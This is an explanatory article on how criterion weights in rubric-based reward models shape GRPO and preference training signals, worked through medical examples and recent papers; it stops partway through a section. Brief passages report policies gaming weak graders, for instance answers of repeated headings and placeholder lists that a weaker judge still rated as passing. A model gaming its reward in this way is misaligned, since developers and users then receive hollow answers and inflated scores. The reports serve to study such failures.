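# Criterion weighting and gradient signal in reward models for training language models

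## How scores on several criteria become a training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers and an update then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many reward models score each answer on several criteria, such as whether a medical reply names the correct diagnosis and whether it tells the user when to see a doctor, and combine those scores into one reward. Criterion weighting is the choice of how much each score counts toward that reward. The update depends on how the rewards of different answers differ, so the criterion weights determine which differences the model learns from. These differences produce the gradient signal, which determines how the update changes the model's parameters.

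A *rubric* is the list of criteria for a prompt, usually with a weight for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that a rubric for language models should state its criteria in plain words, organise them, and split them into independent units that an evaluator can check one at a time. In the finest-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

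### Beyond checkable answers

Before rubrics, rewards for language models came mostly from human preferences or automatic checks. To use preferences, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The model's single score is opaque and can reflect length or formatting instead of quality. Automatic checks compare a result with the known solution or run a program against tests. They suit mathematics and code, but no such test exists for whether medical advice is complete.

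Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treated the automatic check as a rubric with a single criterion and trained models on longer rubrics in medicine and science. The approach spread quickly, partly because developers can read why an answer scored badly and can change what training rewards by editing a criterion (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). The survey names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production systems whose technical reports indicate the use of rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often with only partial documentation. A drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the reward depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

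### One prompt, four answers

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one conversation, a user who takes cough syrup every morning and has an energy drink every day feels jittery and asks whether to be concerned. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the rubric for this conversation, and three of the criteria serve as an example here. The first, with weight 7, is met if the answer recommends checking the ingredients on the syrup's label. The second, with weight 9, is met if the answer advises changing caffeine intake and seeing whether the jitteriness improves. The third, also with weight 9, is met if the answer recommends seeking medical evaluation in cases such as severe anxiety or panic.

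The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it chooses words partly at random. Each answer is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt; the example here uses four.

Next, a language model called a *judge* decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Tyagi and colleagues called their judge separately for every criterion on every rollout, and it returned a one-sentence reason and a verdict of 0 or 1. Other designs give finer scores. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) let the judge award part of a criterion's weight and gave the judge a source passage that the policy never saw.

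A *multi-head reward model* also scores an answer on several criteria, but without reading them. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a layer to a language model of 8 billion parameters. The layer has 19 outputs, called heads, and each scores the answer on one objective, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. They trained the layer on datasets of answers rated on such objectives. The heads take little compute to run, but their objectives are fixed during training, whereas a judge can take new criteria with every prompt.

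The usual way to combine the scores is a *weighted sum*. For an answer $y$ with score $s_j(y)$ on criterion $j$ and weight $w_j$, the reward is

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An answer that recommends checking the label and changing caffeine intake but never mentions a medical evaluation gets (7 + 9)/25 = 0.64. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with longer and shorter rubrics, though some implementations omit this step.

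Then the training method compares the rollouts. The most common method with rubric rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

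$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. In the table below, rollout A has the verdicts that Tyagi and colleagues report for their sample answer, and the other three rows are invented.

| Rollout | Label (7) | Caffeine (9) | Medical evaluation (9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
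| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | −1.41 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |

The mean reward is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.255, so rollout B's advantage is (1.00 − 0.64)/0.255 = 1.41. The exact size depends on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, B's advantage would be 1.22.

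Finally, the policy is updated using each rollout's advantage, which applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout. The update raises the probability of the tokens in B and lowers that of the tokens in C. A and D sit exactly at the mean, so they add nothing to the reward part of the update. GRPO clips the update to remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, which was 20% in the runs of Bhattarai and colleagues. It also penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training.

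Rollout A omits the medical evaluation and rollout D omits the caffeine advice, yet their rewards are equal, so this group does not train the policy to favor either. Suppose a physician decides that the medical evaluation matters twice as much as the caffeine advice and sets the weights to 12 and 6. With the same answers and verdicts, the reward of A falls to 0.52 and that of D rises to 0.76, and their advantages become −0.45 and +0.45. The policy now learns to mention the evaluation even at the expense of the caffeine advice.

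Bhattarai and colleagues express the general rule as an identity: the gap in reward between two rollouts equals the sum of their score differences, each multiplied by its criterion's share of the total weight. The optimiser receives only the total. *CompoWorld* (2026) rewrites the GRPO advantage in the same spirit. Let $b_{ij}$ be the verdict on rollout $i$ for criterion $j$, $p_j$ the criterion's pass rate (the share of the group that satisfies it), $W$ the total weight and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

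$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(b_{ij} - p_j)}{W\,\sigma},$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For rollout B under the original weights, the caffeine and evaluation criteria each contribute 9 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.5. The label criterion contributes 7 × (1 − 1) = 0, because all four rollouts satisfy it. The total of 9, divided by 25 and then by 0.255, gives 1.41 again.

Real judges' scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria vary, although the arithmetic assumes they are always 1 and 0 respectively. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it and for answers that do not. A criterion with a weight of 9 and a gap of 0.4 has an influence of 3.6, while one with a weight of 7 and a gap of 0.9 has an influence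 of 6.3.

### Where the weights come from, and where they act

So far the weights have acted in one place, the training of the policy. They can also act earlier, when developers learn a reward from preference pairs. The standard tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It takes the chance that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ to depend only on the difference between their rewards:

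$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's probability to 73%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred answer, which is about 0.31 when that answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

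If the reward is a weighted sum, its weights can be fitted to preference comparisons. Suppose a physician compares rollouts A and D and prefers D. With weights of 9 and 9, the predicted probability of that choice is 50%. Changing the weights to 6 and 12 makes D's reward 0.24 higher than A's and raises the probability to 56%. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability can never be very high without scaling, so Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number that they fit along with the other parameters. If that number is 10, the same difference of 0.24 gives a probability of 92%.

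In some reward models, the weight on each criterion's head varies with the prompt, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little in a mathematics exercise. A small network takes the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights, one per head, that sum to 1. This network is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. One model can also be trained on preferences and ratings together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) puts a head for overall preference on the same underlying network as the heads for individual attributes.

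*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a rubric of 329 items describing behaviours. A language model scores candidate answers on these items and also ranks the answers, guided by a constitution (a written set of principles). A linear model then finds the weights that best predict the rankings from the scores, and those weights become the starting reward for fine-tuning. Many items describe behaviour that rarely or never appeared in the experiments, so the data provided little evidence about their weights. For two of the three models in the study, the resulting reward agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those agree with one another; for GPT-OSS 20B the agreement was weaker. The same model scored the answers, ranked them and was later fine-tuned, so the weights reflect that model's reading of the constitution and may not match what people would choose.

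Fitting to preferences and policy training both learn from differences between answers. Fitting to preferences adjusts the criterion weights on a fixed set of answers. Policy training usually keeps those weights fixed and changes the answers, so the differences it learns from may disappear after a few hundred updates.

### Two meanings of a weight

A physician who gives the medical evaluation a weight of 9 is judging how much worse an answer is for patients if it omits the evaluation. This is the criterion's importance, and it does not depend on which model writes the answer. Training also uses the weight as the criterion's emphasis, meaning how much the criterion should shape the next update. The right emphasis depends on what the policy currently does. In the example, raising the label criterion's weight from 7 to 70 would leave all four advantages unchanged.

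Tyagi and colleagues argue that the ordinary weighted sum conflates a criterion's importance with how much the model can currently learn from it. To check whether this matters in practice, they sampled groups of rollouts from two models on 1,300 prompts and compared each criterion's human weight with how much the verdicts on it varied within the group. The two were essentially uncorrelated, so a high weight did not indicate that the model could currently learn anything from the criterion.

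One remedy is to keep the human weight and multiply it by a separate factor that follows the policy's recent rollouts, as Tyagi and colleagues do. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly starts from a base weight for each of four classes (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication) and scales it up or down according to the errors the policy still makes. Its principle is that "reweighting should change emphasis, not what the rubric values." Keeping the original weights separate also protects evaluation. On their own image-and-text dataset, Tyagi and colleagues scored every trained model with the original human weights, whatever reward it had trained on, so a change of emphasis could not be mistaken for better answers.

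Importance still matters in training. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derived importance weights by asking a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the resulting reward. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers to general instructions, improved by 40.87% over the model before this training, against 14.12% with equal weights. This fits the case of rollouts A and D, where two criteria both vary within the group and the reward has to determine which one the policy should favour. A reward based on variation alone would push the policy as hard on a point of style as on the advice to see a doctor, if the rollouts differed on both.

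## Why a criterion that every answer satisfies teaches nothing

All four rollouts in the cough-syrup example recommended checking the label, so the label criterion added nothing to any advantage. The same is true of any criterion on which every rollout in a group gets the same score, whatever the criterion's weight.

Call a criterion *saturated* if every rollout in the group satisfies it. Let $w_s$ be its weight, $W$ the total weight of the rubric, and $c_i$ the combined weight of the other criteria that rollout $i$ satisfies. The reward of rollout $i$ and the mean reward of the group are

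$$r_i = \frac{w_s + c_i}{W}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{w_s + \bar c}{W},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the $c_i$. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{c_i - \bar c}{W}.$$

The criterion raises every reward, and therefore the mean, by $w_s/W$, so subtracting the mean removes this increase. An *unreached* criterion, which no rollout satisfies, adds zero to every reward and to the mean, so the policy learns nothing from it either. Graded scores also cancel if the judge gives every rollout the same score, as does a penalty that every rollout incurs.

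If all the answers in a group get the same result on every criterion, their rewards are equal and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage formula would then divide zero by zero, so Tyagi and colleagues set the advantages of such a group to zero, whether its answers were all excellent or all useless. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) traces tied groups almost entirely to rubrics whose criteria every answer now satisfies, and hardly ever to rubrics that every answer fails.

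### Pass rates between the extremes

A *contrastive* criterion, which some rollouts satisfy and others do not, survives the subtraction. The variance of its verdicts measures how far it separates the group. At a pass rate of $p$, the mean verdict is $p$. Passing rollouts lie $1-p$ above the mean and failing ones lie $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A pass/fail criterion with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.0475 at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$, and zero at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

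The signal also becomes irregular in small groups. Suppose the policy satisfies a criterion 95% of the time. All eight rollouts in a group satisfy it with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about two groups in three provide no information about the criterion. In most of the remaining 34%, a single rollout fails, and the variance within the group is 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.109, more than twice the long-run value. Larger groups are more likely to include a failure. A group of 32 rollouts contains at least one about 81% of the time, but requires four times as much sampling and judging.

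If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers will be unanimous, either all correct or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using solve rates from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of eight would be unanimous for 44% of the problems and groups of 64 for 17%. No group size helps with the 11.2% that the model always or never solved.

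Bay and Yearick also show how the variance sets the size of the update when the whole reward is one pass/fail verdict. For each rollout, some direction in parameter space makes that rollout more probable. The GRPO update is the average direction of the passing rollouts minus that of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The same algebra gives the update for a rubric:

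$$g = \frac{1}{W\sigma}\sum_j w_j\, p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta_j.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the passing-minus-failing direction for criterion $j$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total rewards. The formula covers the reward part of the first update on a newly sampled group of answers, before clipping has any effect. *CompoWorld* likewise splits the gradient into one term per criterion. A criterion's term is zero when every answer in the group gets the same result on it.

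### A rubric with four criteria

Suppose a user describes recurring headaches on one side of the head and asks what they could be. A clinician writes four criteria, and the policy samples eight rollouts.

| Criterion | Weight $w$ | Passes (of 8) | $p(1-p)$ | $w^2p(1-p)$ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: says which symptoms need emergency care | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B: takes account of the user's other medicines | 3 | 7 | 0.109 | 0.98 | 29% |
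| C: names the correct diagnosis | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 67% |
| D: suggests keeping a headache diary | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.11 | 3% |

The shares are calculated on the assumption that the criteria are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the probability of passing another. The variance of the weighted sum is then the sum of the terms $w^2p(1-p)$, which is 3.34 here. Dividing the reward by the total weight of 12 divides every term by 144, so the shares stay the same. Criterion A has 42% of the weight but contributes none of the variance, while C has 25% of the weight and contributes two-thirds of the variance.

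The variance understates how much a criterion with a small weight contributes to the update, because the weights are squared in the variance but not in the formula for $g$. The factors $w\,p(1-p)$ for B, C and D are 0.33, 0.75 and 0.11, so D accounts for 9% of their sum but only 3% of the variance. A criterion's actual contribution also depends on the directions $\Delta_j$, which cannot be determined from the verdicts.

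The total of 3.34 assumes that the verdicts on B and C are independent, but with these pass counts they cannot be exactly uncorrelated. If the one rollout that fails B also fails C, the two criteria reinforce each other and the total rises by 1.125. If that rollout passes C, they partly offset each other and the total falls by the same amount.

### Whether saturated weight dilutes the reward

A common complaint about fixed weights is that saturated criteria dilute the reward, and the arithmetic seems to support it. Because A takes 5 of the 12 points, passing C raises the reward by 3/12 = 0.25. Without A, it would raise the reward by 3/7 = 0.43. Since the reward is divided by the total weight, including A shrinks every difference between two rollouts to 58% of what it would be without A.

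Tyagi and colleagues call a criterion's share of the weight within its category its "training pressure" and treat the pressure on saturated and unreached criteria as wasted. When they moved weight towards contrastive criteria, the spread of rewards within a group, measured before GRPO standardises them, rose by 25–37% on average. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward combining all the classes of criteria had a within-group variance of 0.10, against 0.20 for the instruction-following class alone, and concludes that combining them weakens the learning signal.

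GRPO, however, goes on to divide by the group's standard deviation. Adding the constant $w_s/W$ to every reward does not change the standard deviation, and dividing by $W$ scales it by $1/W$. Hence

$$A_i = \frac{(c_i - \bar c)/W}{\text{std}(c)/W} = \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\text{std}(c)}.$$

Both $w_s$ and $W$ cancel, so changing the weight on a fully saturated criterion doesn't change any advantage, as long as the other criteria distinguish between at least some of the rollouts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any positive number dividing all the rewards in a group cancels. The tiny constant in the denominator makes the cancellation very slightly inexact.

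The table gives the advantage, at three weights on A, of a headache rollout that satisfies A, B and C but not D. The standard deviation is calculated under the independence assumption.

| Weight of A | Reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.607 | 0.261 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.771 | 0.152 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.982 | 0.952 | 0.032 | 0.96 |

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) illustrates how completely standardisation can cancel the scale of a reward. It trained agents with an additional reward for their predictions and varied that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range. The size of the standardised signal showed no trend across the range, and training collapsed at every setting.

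A wider spread before standardisation is therefore weak evidence of a stronger update. But the reweighting by Tyagi and colleagues both widens the spread and changes the ratios between the contrastive criteria, and standardisation does not remove the changes in those ratios.

### When saturated weight does matter

Saturated weight affects training when advantages are not scaled by the group's own standard deviation. The simplest case is a method that does not divide at all, such as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, or RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. The rollout in the table then has an advantage of 0.146 with A in the rubric and 0.25 without it. If every prompt had the same proportion of saturated weight, a higher learning rate would compensate. Where the proportions differ, prompts with mostly saturated rubrics lose influence relative to the rest of the batch.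 A developer may accept this because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when the rewards barely differ, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows.

A saturated criterion can dilute its neighbours when weights are normalised within categories. The category-balanced reward that Tyagi and colleagues use computes a weighted average inside each category and then averages the categories. Suppose A and C are in one category and B and D in another. C then counts for 3/8 of its category and B for 3/4, so B has twice the influence of C although the clinician gave them equal weights. Removing the saturated criterion, A, gives C the full weight of its category and, on the independence assumption, raises its share of the reward variance from 34% to 79%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward cannot undo the dilution, because it rescales C and B equally and the ratio between them has changed.

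Some trainers standardise rewards using statistics from the whole batch. If they subtract each group's own mean but divide by the batch's standard deviation, prompts with much saturated weight lose influence, as they do without any division. If they subtract the batch's mean instead of the group's, the constant reward from saturated criteria no longer cancels within the group. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.5, a headache rollout that satisfies only A and B gets 0.67 and a positive advantage, although it misses the diagnosis. This uniform shift in the group's advantages averages out over many samples, because a policy cannot make all of its answers more probable at once, but it adds noise to any single update.

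Lastly, A can change the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In GRPO this penalty is a separate term with a fixed coefficient. When the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, A changes neither the advantages nor the balance. Without the division, A shrinks the reward differences to 7/12 of their size, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient by 12/7, or about 1.7, so the policy stays closer to the starting model. Other trainers subtract the penalty from each rollout's reward before they compute the advantage. A then shifts the balance even with the division, because it shrinks the rubric part of the reward but not the penalty. A length penalty of fixed size gains influence in the same way.

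### Pairs of answers

Preference data have no group mean to subtract, but the same cancellation occurs in the difference between two answers. Let the reward be a plain weighted sum, and let $d_j = s_j(a) - s_j(b)$ be the difference between the scores of answers $a$ and $b$ on criterion $j$. The Bradley-Terry probability $P$ that people prefer $a$ depends only on the margin

$$m = r_a - r_b = \sum_j w_j d_j.$$

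If both answers satisfy criterion $j$, or neither does, then $d_j = 0$ and the criterion adds nothing to the margin.

Nor does such a pair help to fit the criterion's weight. When people preferred $a$, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $w_j$ is $-(1-P)\,d_j$, which is zero. More comparisons of the same kind do not help. The *Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, and one pair provides

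$$I(w_j) = P(1-P)\,d_j^2$$

about the weight of criterion $j$. This too is zero when the answers agree on it.

Two answers drawn independently from a policy that passes a criterion with probability $p$ will differ on that criterion with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance of the pass/fail result. Only pairs that differ carry information about the criterion's weight. At $p = 0.5$ that is half of all pairs, and at $p = 0.95$ it is only 9.5%. If every answer in the data satisfies the criterion, the comparisons cannot distinguish a weight of zero from a weight of 100. The fitted weight then comes from its starting value or from regularisation, and does not measure how much people care about the criterion.

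The derivation needs a qualification when the weights must sum to 1, as in some multi-head reward models. Raising the weight of a criterion on which the answers agree then lowers the other weights and shrinks the margin between the answers' rewards, so the gradient for that weight may not be zero. This gradient still gives no evidence of the criterion's importance, because it reflects only how large the margin should be, which a separately fitted scale factor can also adjust.

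Information about a criterion's weight is different from information about an answer's quality. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat criteria like exam questions, each with its own difficulty, and calculate how much each verdict reveals about an answer's quality. An exam question that nearly everyone passes reveals little about ability. In their model, when criteria are equally discriminating, a criterion that an answer has a 95% chance of passing provides about a third as much information as one with a 50% chance.

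Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers can make these pairs from a rubric by ranking answers by total score and taking, for example, the highest and the lowest. A criterion that every answer satisfies adds the same amount to every total, so it cannot change the ranking or the choice of pair, whatever its weight. Standard DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so the size of the score gap does not matter.

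The weight on a saturated criterion can still affect training through a filter on score differences. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, to avoid training on close calls. With A in the headache rubric, two rollouts that differ only on C score 0.25 apart, so the filter discards them. Without A, they score 0.43 apart and stay in the data. The developer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold in raw points or as a proportion of the contrastive weight.

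DPO pairs also lack a label that protects the saturated behaviour. The preferred and rejected headache answers both say which symptoms need emergency care, so training on the pair rewards whatever else differs between them. If the policy drifts towards omitting the emergency advice, the existing pairs contain no answer that was rejected for omitting it.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

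For a single prompt, zero variance means no reward gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this to variance that is small but not zero. They proved that the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6L\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of an answer, $\gamma$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the model's predictions of the next token, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If all the probable answers have nearly the same reward, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the expected reward, even when much better answers exist.

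Adam, the usual optimiser, does not fix this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. In the 2023 experiments, three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark had many prompts with low rewards and almost no variance, and reinforcement learning barely raised those rewards. A short phase of training on example answers beforehand helped. For some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after training on examples for all of them. This initial training matters most for criteria that no answer satisfies yet, because the policy must sometimes satisfy a criterion before the answers in a group can differ on it.

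Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned the bound on the gradient into a bound on training time. A small gradient at the start does not by itself imply slow learning, since it might grow quickly. They showed that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the landscape is flat around the starting policy as well as at it. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

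$$\text{Var}^{-1/3},$$

where Var is the reward variance of the initial policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward that developers care about. It is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal rewards to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The second theorem in the 2025 paper states that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while an almost wholly inaccurate one raises the true reward quickly because it gives a much higher reward to one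 answer that happens to be good. The third theorem states that which of two reward models raises the true reward faster can depend on the initial policy. These two theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer, and all three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on real language models, using the 19-headed reward model of Wang and colleagues as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept the same ranking of answers but had smaller gaps between their scores. All the rewards were on a common scale. The table lists the two extreme mixtures, the true reward and its compressed version.

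| Reward | Variance for the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The experimenters trained the policy with RLOO three times for each reward. The compressed reward, despite its perfect accuracy, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward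 models, including one deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy slows training.

Accuracy matters more with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could in some cases fall, because the policy exploited their errors. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

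*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a retrieval task to separate whether a reward varies from whether it improves the model. With a pass/fail reward for finding the right item, only 6.5% of groups had any variance. A finer reward built from retrieval signals provided a gradient, but the trained model's rewritten queries did no better than the originals. Adding expert criteria improved retrieval, and including them mattered far more than how they were weighted.

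Reward variance under a rubric can be low because the differences between rollouts are small or because they are rare. If the differences are small because something has scaled them down, as weight on saturated criteria does, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores them. If they are rare because almost every rollout passes, the division restores only part of the lost signal. In Bay and Yearick's pass/fail case, as the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, the factor that multiplies the update falls from 0.5 to 0.22 with the division and from 0.25 to 0.0475 without it. Rescaling cannot create a difference in a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary runs that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern of their results, and they point out that it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient.

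### When the policy lapses

Removing a saturated criterion does not change the advantages in standard GRPO. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, excludes criteria from the reward if they pass in almost every group. Skipping such criteria can save money when the judge needs a separate call for each one. Yazdani and colleagues choose which criteria to judge by how informative they expect each to be. On rollouts from trained policies, they left 21% of the criteria unjudged, and the advantages had a correlation of 95% with those from full judging.

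But a policy can stop doing something it once did reliably. Updates that improve the diagnosis also change the rest of the answer, and a saturated criterion provides no gradient to counter those changes. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may even encourage the policy to drop emergency advice if the starting model seldom gave it.

Suppose one of the eight headache rollouts omits the emergency symptoms. The pass rate of A falls from 1 to 7/8, and its share of the reward variance rises from zero to 45%, because a criterion's variance scales with the square of its weight and A has a weight of 5. If the rollout that omits the symptoms is the one that satisfies B and C, its advantage changes from +0.96 to −1.06, so the update makes that answer less probable. If the developer had deleted A, the advantage would have stayed at +0.96 and training would have reinforced an answer without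 the emergency advice.

The weight of a saturated criterion therefore has no effect until an answer fails it, and then it determines how strongly that first failure affects training. This is a reason to keep a safety requirement at its full weight even when the policy has met it for hundreds of updates. Methods that lower the weight of saturated criteria usually keep it above zero, as CompoWorld and Tyagi and colleagues do, but this still weakens the effect of a failure. In DRACO's fixed rubric of 21 criteria, the one broken least often was the requirement to use only allowed tools, which the untrained policy broke in 2.8% of rollouts. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight rollouts would contain a violation if failures were independent, and a reward without the criterion would penalize none of these violations.

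A criterion that every answer satisfies provides a training signal again only if an answer fails it and the judge detects the failure. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics with a weaker judge, and the training reward from that judge averaged 94.8% late in the run. On separate test prompts, a stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points after its peak near step 200, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The weaker judge still marked most criteria as satisfied in nearly every answer, so the missing content did little to lower the reward.

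## Finding out which criteria separate a model's answers

A rubric lists the weight of each criterion, but a developer has to measure the pass rate because it depends on the policy. This requires no training, only the starting policy, the rubric and the judge that will later compute the reward.

### Running the measurement

To find out which criteria separate a model's answers, you can start by sampling a group of rollouts for each of a few hundred training prompts, with the temperature and length limit planned for training. A lower temperature makes the rollouts more alike, so more criteria look saturated or unreached than in the real run. Tyagi and colleagues trained with 16 rollouts per prompt at a temperature of 1.0.

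The judge then grades every rollout on every criterion. The individual verdicts are worth keeping because the total reward doesn't show which criteria produced it. Some judge calls fail, and a pass rate based on only a few valid verdicts can be misleading. Tyagi and colleagues update their estimate for a criterion only if at least 75% of the rollouts in the group (12 of 16) have a valid verdict.

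For each criterion, we can record the pass rate $p$, the variance $p(1-p)$ and the weight, and class the criterion as saturated, unreached or contrastive. Graded criteria on which all the rollouts tie at a middling score, such as one point out of two, need their own class. We can then add up the weight in each class.

HealthBench gives negative points for faults such as unsafe advice. If no rollout commits a fault, its criterion has a pass rate of zero, even though the policy is doing what the physicians want. For training, Tyagi and colleagues turn each penalty into a criterion for avoiding the fault, reverse the verdict and make the weight positive. After the same conversion, a criterion for a fault that no rollout commits counts as saturated instead of unreached.

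With 500 prompts, eight criteria each and 16 rollouts per prompt, the judge must give 64,000 verdicts. At the prices that Tyagi and colleagues list, this costs only about $8 with the judge they used in training and $97 with the more accurate one they used for evaluation.

Pass rates should come from each prompt separately, even if all prompts share one rubric, as in the runs with a fixed rubric that *DRACO* used for comparison on its 90 training tasks. A failure rate over all tasks together reveals what the policy gets wrong, but not what GRPO can learn from. A criterion that half of all rollouts fail might pass in every rollout on 45 tasks and fail in every rollout on the other 45, and then no group contains a difference. With equal group sizes,

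$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underset{q}{\text{mean}}\big[p_q(1-p_q)\big] + \underset{q}{\text{Var}}(p_q),$$

where $p_q$ is the pass rate on prompt $q$ and $\bar p$ the overall pass rate. GRPO learns only from the first term on the right, the average variance within groups.

### What two untrained models could learn from

Tyagi and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, took this measurement before designing their reweighting method, POW3R, and used it to compare human weights with variance. The two frozen models were Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B-IT. The 1,300 prompts came from HealthBench's English conversations and from the team's own multimodal dataset, which pairs each prompt with an image. GPT-5.4-mini judged every criterion on every rollout.

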